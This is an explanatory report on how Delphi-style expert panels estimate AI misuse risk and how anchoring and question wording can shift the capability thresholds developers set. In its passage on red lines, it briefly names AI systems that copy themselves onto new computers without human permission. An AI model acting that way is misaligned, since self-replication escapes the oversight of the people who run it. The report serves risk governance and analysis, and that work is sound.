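# How Delphi Panels Can Go Wrong When Experts Set AI Danger Thresholds

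## Delphi panels and AI danger thresholds

The Delphi method is a way to get an estimate from a group of experts without having them meet. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, collects the answers privately, shows the group a summary and invites everyone to reconsider. After a few rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers, usually by taking the median. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that advised the US Air Force, devised the method in the early 1950s to estimate the effects of atomic bombing. Most of its users today work in medicine. In *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, Khodyakov counted about 20,000 articles that use or discuss Delphi, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals.

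Researchers who study AI risk have also adopted the Delphi method. Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that oversee them, want to decide in advance when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting out such thresholds. The thresholds depend on estimates, and where there are no data, a panel of experts is one of the few sources for them. If the panel's procedure raises or lowers its estimate, the threshold can change too.

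### Thresholds, tolerances and red lines

Four terms recur in this debate, and people often use them interchangeably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two of them.

A **capability threshold** is a stated level of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards. One example is the ability to guide someone with no laboratory training through the production of a dangerous virus. Such thresholds are attractive mainly because testers can look for the ability before release.

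A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how many percentage points access to a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. The labels get mixed up in practice. For example, OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what a model can do.

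**Risk tolerance** is how much risk people are willing to accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. If residents would live beside a chemical plant with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fatal leak but would move away at one in a thousand, their tolerance is somewhere between the two. If a regulator picks a number in that range and publishes it, that number is a risk threshold. Some official documents, including the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, also call the published number a "risk tolerance".

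A **red line** is a looser, more political term. It usually means a limit that nobody may cross whatever the benefits, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves onto new computers without human permission. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold can normally carry on once the safeguards are in place, but safeguards don't make it acceptable to cross a red line in the strict sense.

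Delphi panels mostly estimate facts, such as how likely a harm is or how much a given AI ability would add to it. Whether experts should also decide how much risk the public accepts is a separate and more contested question.

### Why ask experts at all

Analysts can estimate a probability from past events, from a model of how the harm comes about, or from expert judgment. Counting past events works well for car crashes but badly for rare events. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. If 100 plants ran at that limit, regulators would expect about one such death in a century, so decades without an accident would be only weak evidence that the plants met the standard.

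The record for AI is even thinner. The most discussed harms, such as a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with a model's help, have no series of past cases from which to compute a rate. Developers also replace their models within months, so even a good record for one model might be a poor guide to its successor. Policy makers in other fields have long relied on experts in this position, which *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes as a mix of imminent decisions, scarce resources and insufficient data.

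How much this helps depends on how much evidence the experts have. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, divided the material available to a decision-maker into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, which lies in between. Dalkey meant Delphi for opinion and doubted the value of giving a decision-maker "refined speculation". Some AI questions arguably call for opinion and others for speculation. A virologist has watched many beginners fail at a laboratory procedure and can make an informed guess at how far good instructions would help them. An estimate of the yearly probability that somebody uses a model to start a pandemic is much closer to speculation. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered AI risk estimates highly unreliable, so they advised companies to base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds and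 to use risk estimates as one input in setting those thresholds.

### The procedure, step by step

Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968) gives the clearest early description of the method. It follows one question, what the world population would be in 2000, through four questionnaires.

The facilitator first chooses the experts, in this case specialists in demography, sociology and population growth. Brown called the choice "an intricate problem" even when everyone knows what kind of expertise is needed. A facilitator might judge candidates by their standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information or self-rated competence, and these criteria will not always lead to the same choices.

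In the first round, each expert privately writes down an estimate and rates from 1 to 4 how competent they feel on that question compared with the other questions in the set. The facilitator then calculates the median, which has half the panel's answers on either side of it, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers.

In the second round the experts see these two figures, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons. Those with low estimates pointed to the spread of birth control, rising prosperity, war and disease, while those with high estimates expected medical advances and better farming.

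For the third round, the facilitator circulates the new median and range with a summary of the reasons, and asks the experts which arguments fail to convince them and why. The assumptions behind the numbers start to show at this stage. The experts expected the death rate to fall from 19 per 1,000 people to between 10 and 17, and the birth rate to fall from 36 per 1,000 to between 15 and 26. A median alone would have hidden how widely these forecasts differ, since their extremes imply anything from a slowly shrinking world population to one that grows almost as fast as it did in the 1960s.

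In the fourth round the experts read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of the final estimates is the panel's answer.

Delphi practice varies at nearly every step. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, described a version in which only experts whose answers lie far from the median, for instance outside the interquartile range, have to justify them, which gives dissenters extra work. Some facilitators stop when the panel reaches consensus, others after a preset number of rounds. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, combined 12 reviews of 883 Delphi exercises and found that two or three rounds are typical. Panels ranged from 3 to 731 experts, though most had no more than a few dozen.

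A simple argument supports taking the median of the panel's final answers. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those people make up at least half the panel. The same reasoning applies if the true value lies below the median. So the median is always at least as accurate as half the experts. Dalkey, who set out this argument in 1969, rightly called it "a very weak statement", because if the whole panel is wrong by a factor of ten, doing better than half of it is of little use. Dalkey also pointed out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

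### What the features were meant to prevent

The obvious alternative to Delphi's questionnaires is a meeting. The RAND researchers thought poorly of meetings and designed each feature of Delphi to counter a particular way committees go wrong.

Delphi made responses anonymous to keep one member from dominating the group. Psychologists had found that whoever talks most in a group has a large influence on its conclusion, and Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. On an anonymous questionnaire, nobody can dominate by talking, and panelists can't tell a junior expert's number from a famous one's.

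Controlled feedback was meant to deal with what Dalkey called noise. Much of the conversation in a committee serves the interests of individuals or the group and does little to solve the problem, even when it sounds relevant. In a Delphi exercise, the experts hear from each other only through the facilitator's summary. This cuts out the noise, but it also gives the facilitator a lot of power over what the experts learn.

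Repeated rounds give experts a chance to change their minds. They are less reluctant to drop a figure they wrote on a private form than one they defended aloud in front of colleagues. Later rounds also draw their attention to considerations they overlooked or dismissed too quickly the first time.

The statistical summary was meant to reduce pressure to conform. A committee that must agree on a conclusion pressures its holdouts, but a facilitator who will take the median anyway does not need them to give in. Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to still differ in the last round. Many later users have treated consensus as the goal, which brings back some of the pressure that the median was supposed to remove.

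These protections have drawbacks. According to Khodyakov, panel members often want to know something about each other and talk directly, so they can put answers in context and perhaps settle disagreements. Anonymity also spreads responsibility. Dalkey saw this as an advantage because it frees people to say what they think, but it also means that no named person has to defend the final number. Dalkey conceded in 1969 that systematic procedures lend the results "an air of objectivity" that may be spurious. That warning seems especially relevant to a figure in a safety policy, where readers may see the number without the spread of answers behind it.

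### The first experiment

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the exercise from which the method grew. RAND had run it for the Air Force about ten years earlier, and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* dates the original secret report to November 1951. The experts took the role of a Soviet planner, chose the best set of American industrial targets and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut US munitions output by a set amount. Mukherjee's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you* (2017) specifies 20-kiloton bombs, about the size of those dropped on Japan, and a cut to a quarter of current output.

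Seven experts took part: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. After the first questionnaire, the researchers interviewed each expert to reconstruct the reasoning behind the estimate, industry by industry. They held more interviews after the third to clear up ambiguities.

The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. Mukherjee reports that by the fifth round they ranged from 167 to 360, and the median had risen from 200 to 276. According to Brown, the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about 3 times the smallest at the end, though Mukherjee's final figures give a ratio closer to 2 to 1.

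It is much harder to say whether the panel got closer to the truth. The Soviet Union never bombed American industry, so there was no correct answer to compare with the panel's estimate of 276. Dalkey acknowledged in 1967 that where nobody can check the estimates, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". The experts may have converged because they learned from each other, felt pressure to conform, or simply thought harder the second time. In a later RAND test with almanac questions, a control group of 11 people answered twice with no feedback, and on most questions their answers converged about as much as those of the group that had feedback. So a narrowing spread is weak evidence that a panel has pooled its knowledge. Studies that score Delphi panels against known answers are a better guide, though they necessarily use different kinds of questions.

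Brown also recorded that while the experts' estimates of how many bombs were needed came closer together, their choices of targets remained quite different, and the steel industry was the only target that all of them included. The same could easily happen on an AI panel, where ten experts might settle on similar probabilities of a catastrophe while picturing different attackers, weapons and failures of defence. Anyone who then chose safeguards based on that agreement would not know which of those scenarios to guard against.

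### Later variants

The procedure Brown described, with anonymous experts, several questionnaires and a statistical summary, is now called classical Delphi. Three methods derived from it are relevant to this report.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method comes from medicine, where panels use it to judge which patients should get a given treatment. The experts rate a list of cases, discuss their disagreements under a moderator, usually in person, and rate the cases again. The discussion ends their anonymity and limits the panel to about 18 people.

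The facilitator of a policy Delphi wants to find out how far apart the experts are. The result is a description of their disagreement, so a panel can succeed even if it stays divided.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, hold a discussion, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the facilitator averages. Nobody tries to bring the panel to consensus.

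These differences affect what a decision-maker receives. An IDEA panel produces an average and a policy Delphi produces a range of positions, and reading either as a number the experts agreed on would be a mistake. The name on a study does not always show which procedure the facilitator followed. In one of the reviews that Niederberger and Spranger examined, only 61% of the articles specified their version of Delphi, and some researchers had modified the method without mentioning it.

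## From expert estimates to an AI threshold

The experts on a panel estimate things like how often attackers would succeed with an AI model's help. To turn these estimates into a capability threshold, someone has to combine them into an amount of harm and compare that amount with a limit. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps. First, a company or regulator defines the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

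### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the harm from each type of attack as a product of three factors:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. Analysts calculate the expected annual harm, N × P × h, once for attackers without AI help and again for attackers with it. The difference is the added harm, which they sum over all attack types in the risk model.

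To find a threshold, they need the AI-assisted figures at several levels of ability. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a regulator that will accept at most $100 million a year of added harm from one kind of extortion:

| AI ability | Attempts a year (N) | Chance of success (P) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1,000 | 5% | $1m | $50m | – |
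| Level 1 | 1,100 | 6% | $1m | $66m | $16m |
| Level 2 | 1,300 | 8% | $1m | $104m | $54m |
| Level 3 | 1,500 | 12% | $1m | $180m | $130m |
| Level 4 | 2,000 | 20% | $1m | $400m | $350m |

Level 3 is the lowest level at which the added harm exceeds $100 million, so level 3 is the capability threshold.

P is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because most serious attacks have several steps. If every step has to work, P is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Five steps at 80% each give a P of 33%. If attackers can try more than one route, a panel that considers only one will underestimate P. For example, if two independent routes work 20% and 30% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 44% chance of succeeding.

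Anterola and colleagues also multiply the AI-assisted harm by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public interface and lower if the developer vets its users. It can go above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because users can then remove the safeguards. A model might therefore be acceptable only if access is limited to a few vetted users.

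### Which way an error moves the threshold

Suppose the panel in the example estimates an 8% chance of success at level 3, when the true chance is 12%. The added harm at level 3 then appears to be $70 million, which is under the limit, so the capability threshold moves up to level 4. The developer can release a level 3 model with no extra safeguards, and the public bears $130 million of added harm a year.

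If the panel makes the opposite mistake and estimates a 12% chance of success at level 2 instead of 8%, the added harm at that level appears to be $106 million, so the threshold drops to level 2. The developer then has to add safeguards to a model that would have caused about half the harm the regulator was willing to accept.

In general, **when experts underestimate the harm AI adds, the capability threshold ends up too high and safeguards come late.** Overestimates have the opposite effect. Experts can also misjudge the added harm by being wrong about the world without AI. If they overestimated how often unaided attackers succeed, at 9% instead of 5%, their estimate of the added harm at level 3 would shrink to $90 million and the threshold would again move up to level 4, delaying safeguards.

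Modest errors in the same direction compound quickly because the calculation multiplies the estimates. A panel that puts each of the three factors 20% too low will underestimate AI-assisted harm by about half. In an attack with ten steps, a 10% underestimate at every step cuts P to about a third of its true value.

Such errors are more likely to change the decision when the estimate is close to the limit. Anterola and colleagues studied cybercrime, which costs the world about $500 billion a year by the estimate they use. They estimated that unrestricted public access to the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the true figure would exceed their reference level of $1 billion. The estimate for access limited to vetted users was much closer to the reference level and depended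 on the assumptions. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, for illustration, and left out the ways AI could help defenders. They want later versions to take inputs from IDEA panels, incident records and tests of real safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has a finished product, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce low risk estimates, which would push its capability thresholds up. Thresholds can also end up stricter than the risk justifies. Koessler and colleagues observed that in 2024, companies seemed to ask mainly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

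### Three studies that asked experts for numbers

The calculation needs numbers for abilities that AI models may not have yet. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to get some of them from cybersecurity experts. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), covered one step of one attack. It asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop working malware with the help of a language model.

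The researchers defined the levels of ability using Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took. They picked five tasks, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts to imagine that each in turn was the hardest one the language model could solve. The study followed the IDEA protocol, giving the experts seven and a half minutes per task to read the material and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was being asked.

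The experts started from a supplied figure of 25% for a group with no AI help. They estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Much of the width of the higher range came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. That range was hypothetical in early 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the best Cybench scores at about 93% and ruled out the benchmark because it was too easy to distinguish new models. Taken at face value, the pilot's estimate for current models is therefore 40–65%. This covers only one part of P, and the pilot had no figures for N or h, so it could not place a threshold.

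In SaferAI's second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues attempted the whole calculation. They built nine risk models, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, and split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year. They took their figures for the world without AI from crime statistics, case studies and reviews by specialists.

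They put one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses, to a panel of nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 they had approached. This study also used the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) led the online discussion. For each of ten quantities at each of five levels of ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert therefore had 50 sets of estimates to make. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges to see how the uncertainty in each factor carried through to the total. Such simulations usually make many thousands of draws.

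Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined model became more capable. This is a problem for setting thresholds, because the most capable models matter most. Probabilities may have produced less disagreement partly because they cannot exceed 100%.

Getting human estimates for all nine models would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model answer as five simulated experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and the humans sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more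 than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were, the other eight models probably understate the risk, and thresholds based on them would be too high.

In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI systems of 2025 caused more expected harm than attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. That seems right to me, since eight of the nine sets of numbers contain almost no independent human judgment.

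The largest of the three studies had a broader aim. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to AI-enabled weapons. They ran a more traditional Delphi panel, with three rounds of online questionnaires between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and read the anonymous reasons behind them.

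For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each outcome was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

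The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The averages were highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the limit that British nuclear regulators apply to the death of a member of the public. But the study's definition of catastrophe covers very different events. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and an expert counted losses over all five years, AI would have to add only 4% to reach $100 billion. A reader who pictures a million deaths will think the 10% refers to something much worse than some of the experts may have had in mind.

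Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold, although they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. Their results could help a regulator choose which risks need thresholds. But the researchers did not ask how the danger would change with a model's abilities, so their results cannot show where to set those thresholds.

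### Company thresholds at the end of 2026

The thresholds that matter most today are in the safety frameworks of the leading developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for abilities that could open up new ones. The framework Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025 has "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, "tracked capability levels".

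Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the versions in force in spring 2026. In simplified form, the lower thresholds were:

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | No threshold |
| OpenAI (High) | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale |
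| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The companies mean roughly the same thing by their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but they differ on cyberattacks. Two models from April 2026 show the consequences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed it as High, added safeguards and restricted access to some functions. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied, because the company had removed cyberattacks from its list in February. The policy still allowed Anthropic to take precautions, but comparing only the formal thresholds would not have shown which model was more dangerous.

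Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the N × P × h calculation because it refers to expected harm, but it uses the phrase "severe scale" instead of a number. The other two companies describe what a model can do without stating how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues call the companies' thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

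Vague wording also makes it hard to judge revisions. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that would "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models already met this description if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the threshold. By July the threshold covered models that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. The new wording may better describe Anthropic's original concern, or it may set a higher bar. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic had stated the amount of added risk behind each version.

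Companies partly make up for this vagueness by acting before they are sure. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk in 2025 without definitive evidence, and Anthropic took a similar step with Claude Opus 4. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra, citing its own tests and "expert assessments". Such precaution lowers the effective threshold, which partly offsets the danger of underestimating the risk.

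Forecasts can trigger safeguards too. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November because of what it expected from future models, not what current ones had done. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. The company has therefore already acted on the kind of forecast that people usually ask a Delphi panel to make.

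### What the laws require

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as the risk of an AI model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures set the severity of the harm but not its probability, so they supply only half of a risk threshold. California's figures also apply to a single incident, whereas N × P × h gives a yearly average. A thousand frauds of $1 million each would total $1 billion, but none would come near the legal definition.

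California penalises developers who fail to follow the frameworks they have written, but it sets no capability threshold of its own. What the law can hold a company to therefore depends largely on the threshold the company chose.

The EU's AI Act does set a numerical threshold, but for computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test for serious risks and reduce them. Koessler and colleagues see such limits as a first filter, because computing power is a poor guide to danger. A code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and California's law. Anterola and colleagues see the code as a possible way to enforce a minimum threshold across companies, but found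 no existing instrument that does so.

More rules may follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and that a revised federal bill was before Congress. Neither was law then.

**No threshold in force at the end of 2026 appears to rest on a Delphi panel.** A company may have consulted one without publishing it, but the public reasons for today's thresholds are tests, trials, legal definitions and the companies' own judgment. Anterola and colleagues did the full calculation for cyberattacks but did not base their proposed threshold on it. They would require safeguards once a model can reliably be shown to complete the 32-step attack at least some of the time, regardless of the dollar figures.

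### The case for panels on biological risk

There is no equivalent test for biological weapons, which is where Anterola and colleagues see the greatest need for Delphi-style panels. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and known software flaws, but no such record exists for sophisticated biological attacks.

Experiments help with parts of the problem. In a 2024 trial by RAND, teams with a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. Models have improved greatly since. In trials at Anthropic, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a written protocol as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Its successor seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small, and Anterola and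 colleagues warn that the differences could be noise.

A better score on paper may not make an attack much more likely to succeed. Some stages mainly require information, which current models already supply very well. Others require materials or practical skill, and more help with information will barely change P if most attackers fail at those stages. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to weaken those barriers over time. A panel should therefore ask how far AI raises the chance of success at each stage, especially those that stop most attackers now.

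They want panels to include specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence, and to train them in giving calibrated probabilities. Existing exercises all have limitations. The RAND trial assessed whole plans rather than separate stages, outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's trials, and SaferAI's stage-by-stage study was about cyberattacks. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on a biological version, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

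Anterola and colleagues raise the strongest objection themselves, which is that nobody can check the answers against attacks that have never happened. A panel can make expert opinion more explicit and attach a range to it, but its numbers are still opinion. For some stages, they are perhaps what Dalkey called speculation. The quality of the procedure matters more as a result, because no later data will correct a mistake.

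In their sketch of a biological threshold, analysts would combine the panel's estimates for each stage in a Monte Carlo simulation. Safeguards would start when the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in P passed a set level, such as a doubling, meaning that a tenth of the simulated outcomes exceeded that level. The rule is deliberately cautious, since a panel that is very unsure will trigger it sooner. But experts who get the most likely value right could still delay safeguards by giving ranges that are too narrow.

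## Question wording, supplied numbers and anchoring

Before the experts in SaferAI's pilot made their estimates, the researchers gave them the 25% baseline for criminals working without AI. Experts need background like this, but a number they have already seen can pull their own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. On a Delphi panel, the anchor can be a figure in the question, the answer an expert has just given to a similar question, or the expert's own answer from an earlier round. The group's median can be an anchor too, though experts may also move towards it because they want to agree with their colleagues.

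### How strong the pull is

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

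The effect has held up better than many in psychology. Forty years later, a large international project repeated experiments on 13 effects with 6,344 people. According to *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ten of the effects replicated consistently, and anchoring was among them. The project used four questions, and *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* works out the average answers from its raw data:

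| Question | Low anchor | High anchor | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Strength of pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 47% |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 41% |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 52% |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 25% |

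The last column shows the gap between the two averages as a percentage of the gap between the two anchors. It would be 0% if the anchor made no difference and 100% if people repeated it.

Some of this pull is sensible. Participants in the replication were told as a fact that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, or lower than 45,500, and someone who doesn't know the height can reasonably treat that as a clue. The baseline in a Delphi question is closer to this case than to a random number from a wheel of fortune, because it usually comes from data or from other forecasters. Experts should give it some weight, but they risk giving it too much.

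Anchors affect experts too. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents inspect a house and gave them different asking prices for it. The agents who saw higher asking prices valued the house more highly. Picking experts who resist anchors isn't realistic, because most tests of susceptibility are too unreliable to tell one person from another. Facilitators can probably worry less about stray numbers elsewhere on the form. When psychologists tried to replicate an experiment with numbers that merely happened to be nearby, they found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

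### The number in the question

Murray and colleagues published the individual answers from the pilot, and the influence of the supplied 25% baseline is easy to see. On the easiest task, six of the seven experts in the table gave first estimates between 25% and 35%. One of them wrote 25.5%, and on the next task another wrote 25.1%. The expert who wrote 25.1% almost certainly started at the baseline and raised it slightly.

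The question more or less invited this, since a useless model would leave the attackers' chances where they were. To see when it becomes a problem, suppose an expert's answer is a weighted average of the supplied baseline, B, and the estimate the expert would have given without seeing it, T:

answer = a × B + (1 − a) × T

Here a is the strength of the pull. The model's apparent contribution is the answer minus the baseline, or (1 − a) × (T − B). With a pull of 40%, the panel reports 60% of the difference it believes AI makes.

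That is enough to move the threshold in the extortion example from the previous section. A panel that covers only 60% of the distance from 5% without AI to 12% at level 3 will answer 9.2%. The added harm at level 3 then appears to be $88 million, which is under the $100 million limit, so the capability threshold moves up to level 4. **If the baseline is about right, anchoring makes AI look less helpful than the experts believe, and safeguards come late.**

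A baseline that is too low can have the opposite effect. If groups really succeed 40% of the time without AI, not the supplied 25%, and 50% of the time with it, the true difference is 10 points. Experts who know the 50% figure but move their answer 40% of the way towards 25% will answer 40%, and the analysts will attribute a 15-point increase to AI.

SaferAI has tested whether an expert would notice wrong numbers. The team falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). They had raised the chance that attackers get their code to run on the victim's systems from 50% to 85%. The expert found this too high and suggested about 60%. He also thought a second figure, raised from 70% to 90%, was a little high, and he disagreed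 with a third, cut from 90% to 25%.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cyberattacks. The expert reviewer objected to all three false values, which is encouraging, but the team had warned him that the scenario might contain some, and reviewers don't normally expect that. His estimate of 60% was also ten points above the original figure, in the direction of the false one. If he would otherwise have given the original figure, the false one shifted his estimate about 29% of the way towards it, though he might have said 60% anyway. Having a second expert review the original figures would have helped to show whether the false figure influenced him. Reviewers could also write down their own figure before they see the team's.

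### The order of the questions

The pilot's experts worked through the five hacking tasks from easiest to hardest. Some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task. In notes on the last task, one expert gave several reasons to think it harder than the others and decided to "grade it a bit higher than the previous one".

The experts could resist this pull. The same person had lowered the estimate for the third task, which seemed more tedious than the second but less creative. The final estimates of the five experts who finished and whose answers counted averaged 27% for the first task, 36% for the second, 35% for the third and 48% for the fourth.

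Some rise in the estimates is expected, because a more capable model should help attackers more. But everyone saw the tasks in the same order, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the order. It could distort the estimates in either direction. An expert who feels that each answer should be higher than the last will overestimate for the most capable models, while one who takes only small steps from the previous answer will underestimate. The pilot's experts reported the first tendency. If they were right about themselves, their estimates for the strongest models are too high, and a threshold based on them would bring in safeguards early.

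### The expert's own earlier answer

In the second round, experts can anchor on their own first answers. In the pilot's first four tasks, 18 of the 24 second answers were less than five points from the same expert's first answer. The experts may have been attached to their first answers, or five minutes of discussion may have given them no good reason to change them.

In the second and third rounds of their study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's previous answers on the questionnaire, which made it even easier to leave them unchanged. An expert who wanted to change a severity estimate had to redistribute the 100 points, while anyone else could click through. The researchers prefilled the answers to save the experts work, and more people might have dropped out if the forms had been blank.

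Pre-filling the form with first-round answers preserves any errors from that round, including those caused by the wording or the scale, but does not itself push estimates up or down. It can also make opinions look more settled than they are. Leaving the form blank for a random half of the panel would show how much difference pre-filling makes.

### Where the scale draws the line

Saeri and colleagues first tried their questionnaire on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they filled it in. This version classed a financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. The experts thought this threshold was too low compared with the other levels, and by existing estimates some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion.

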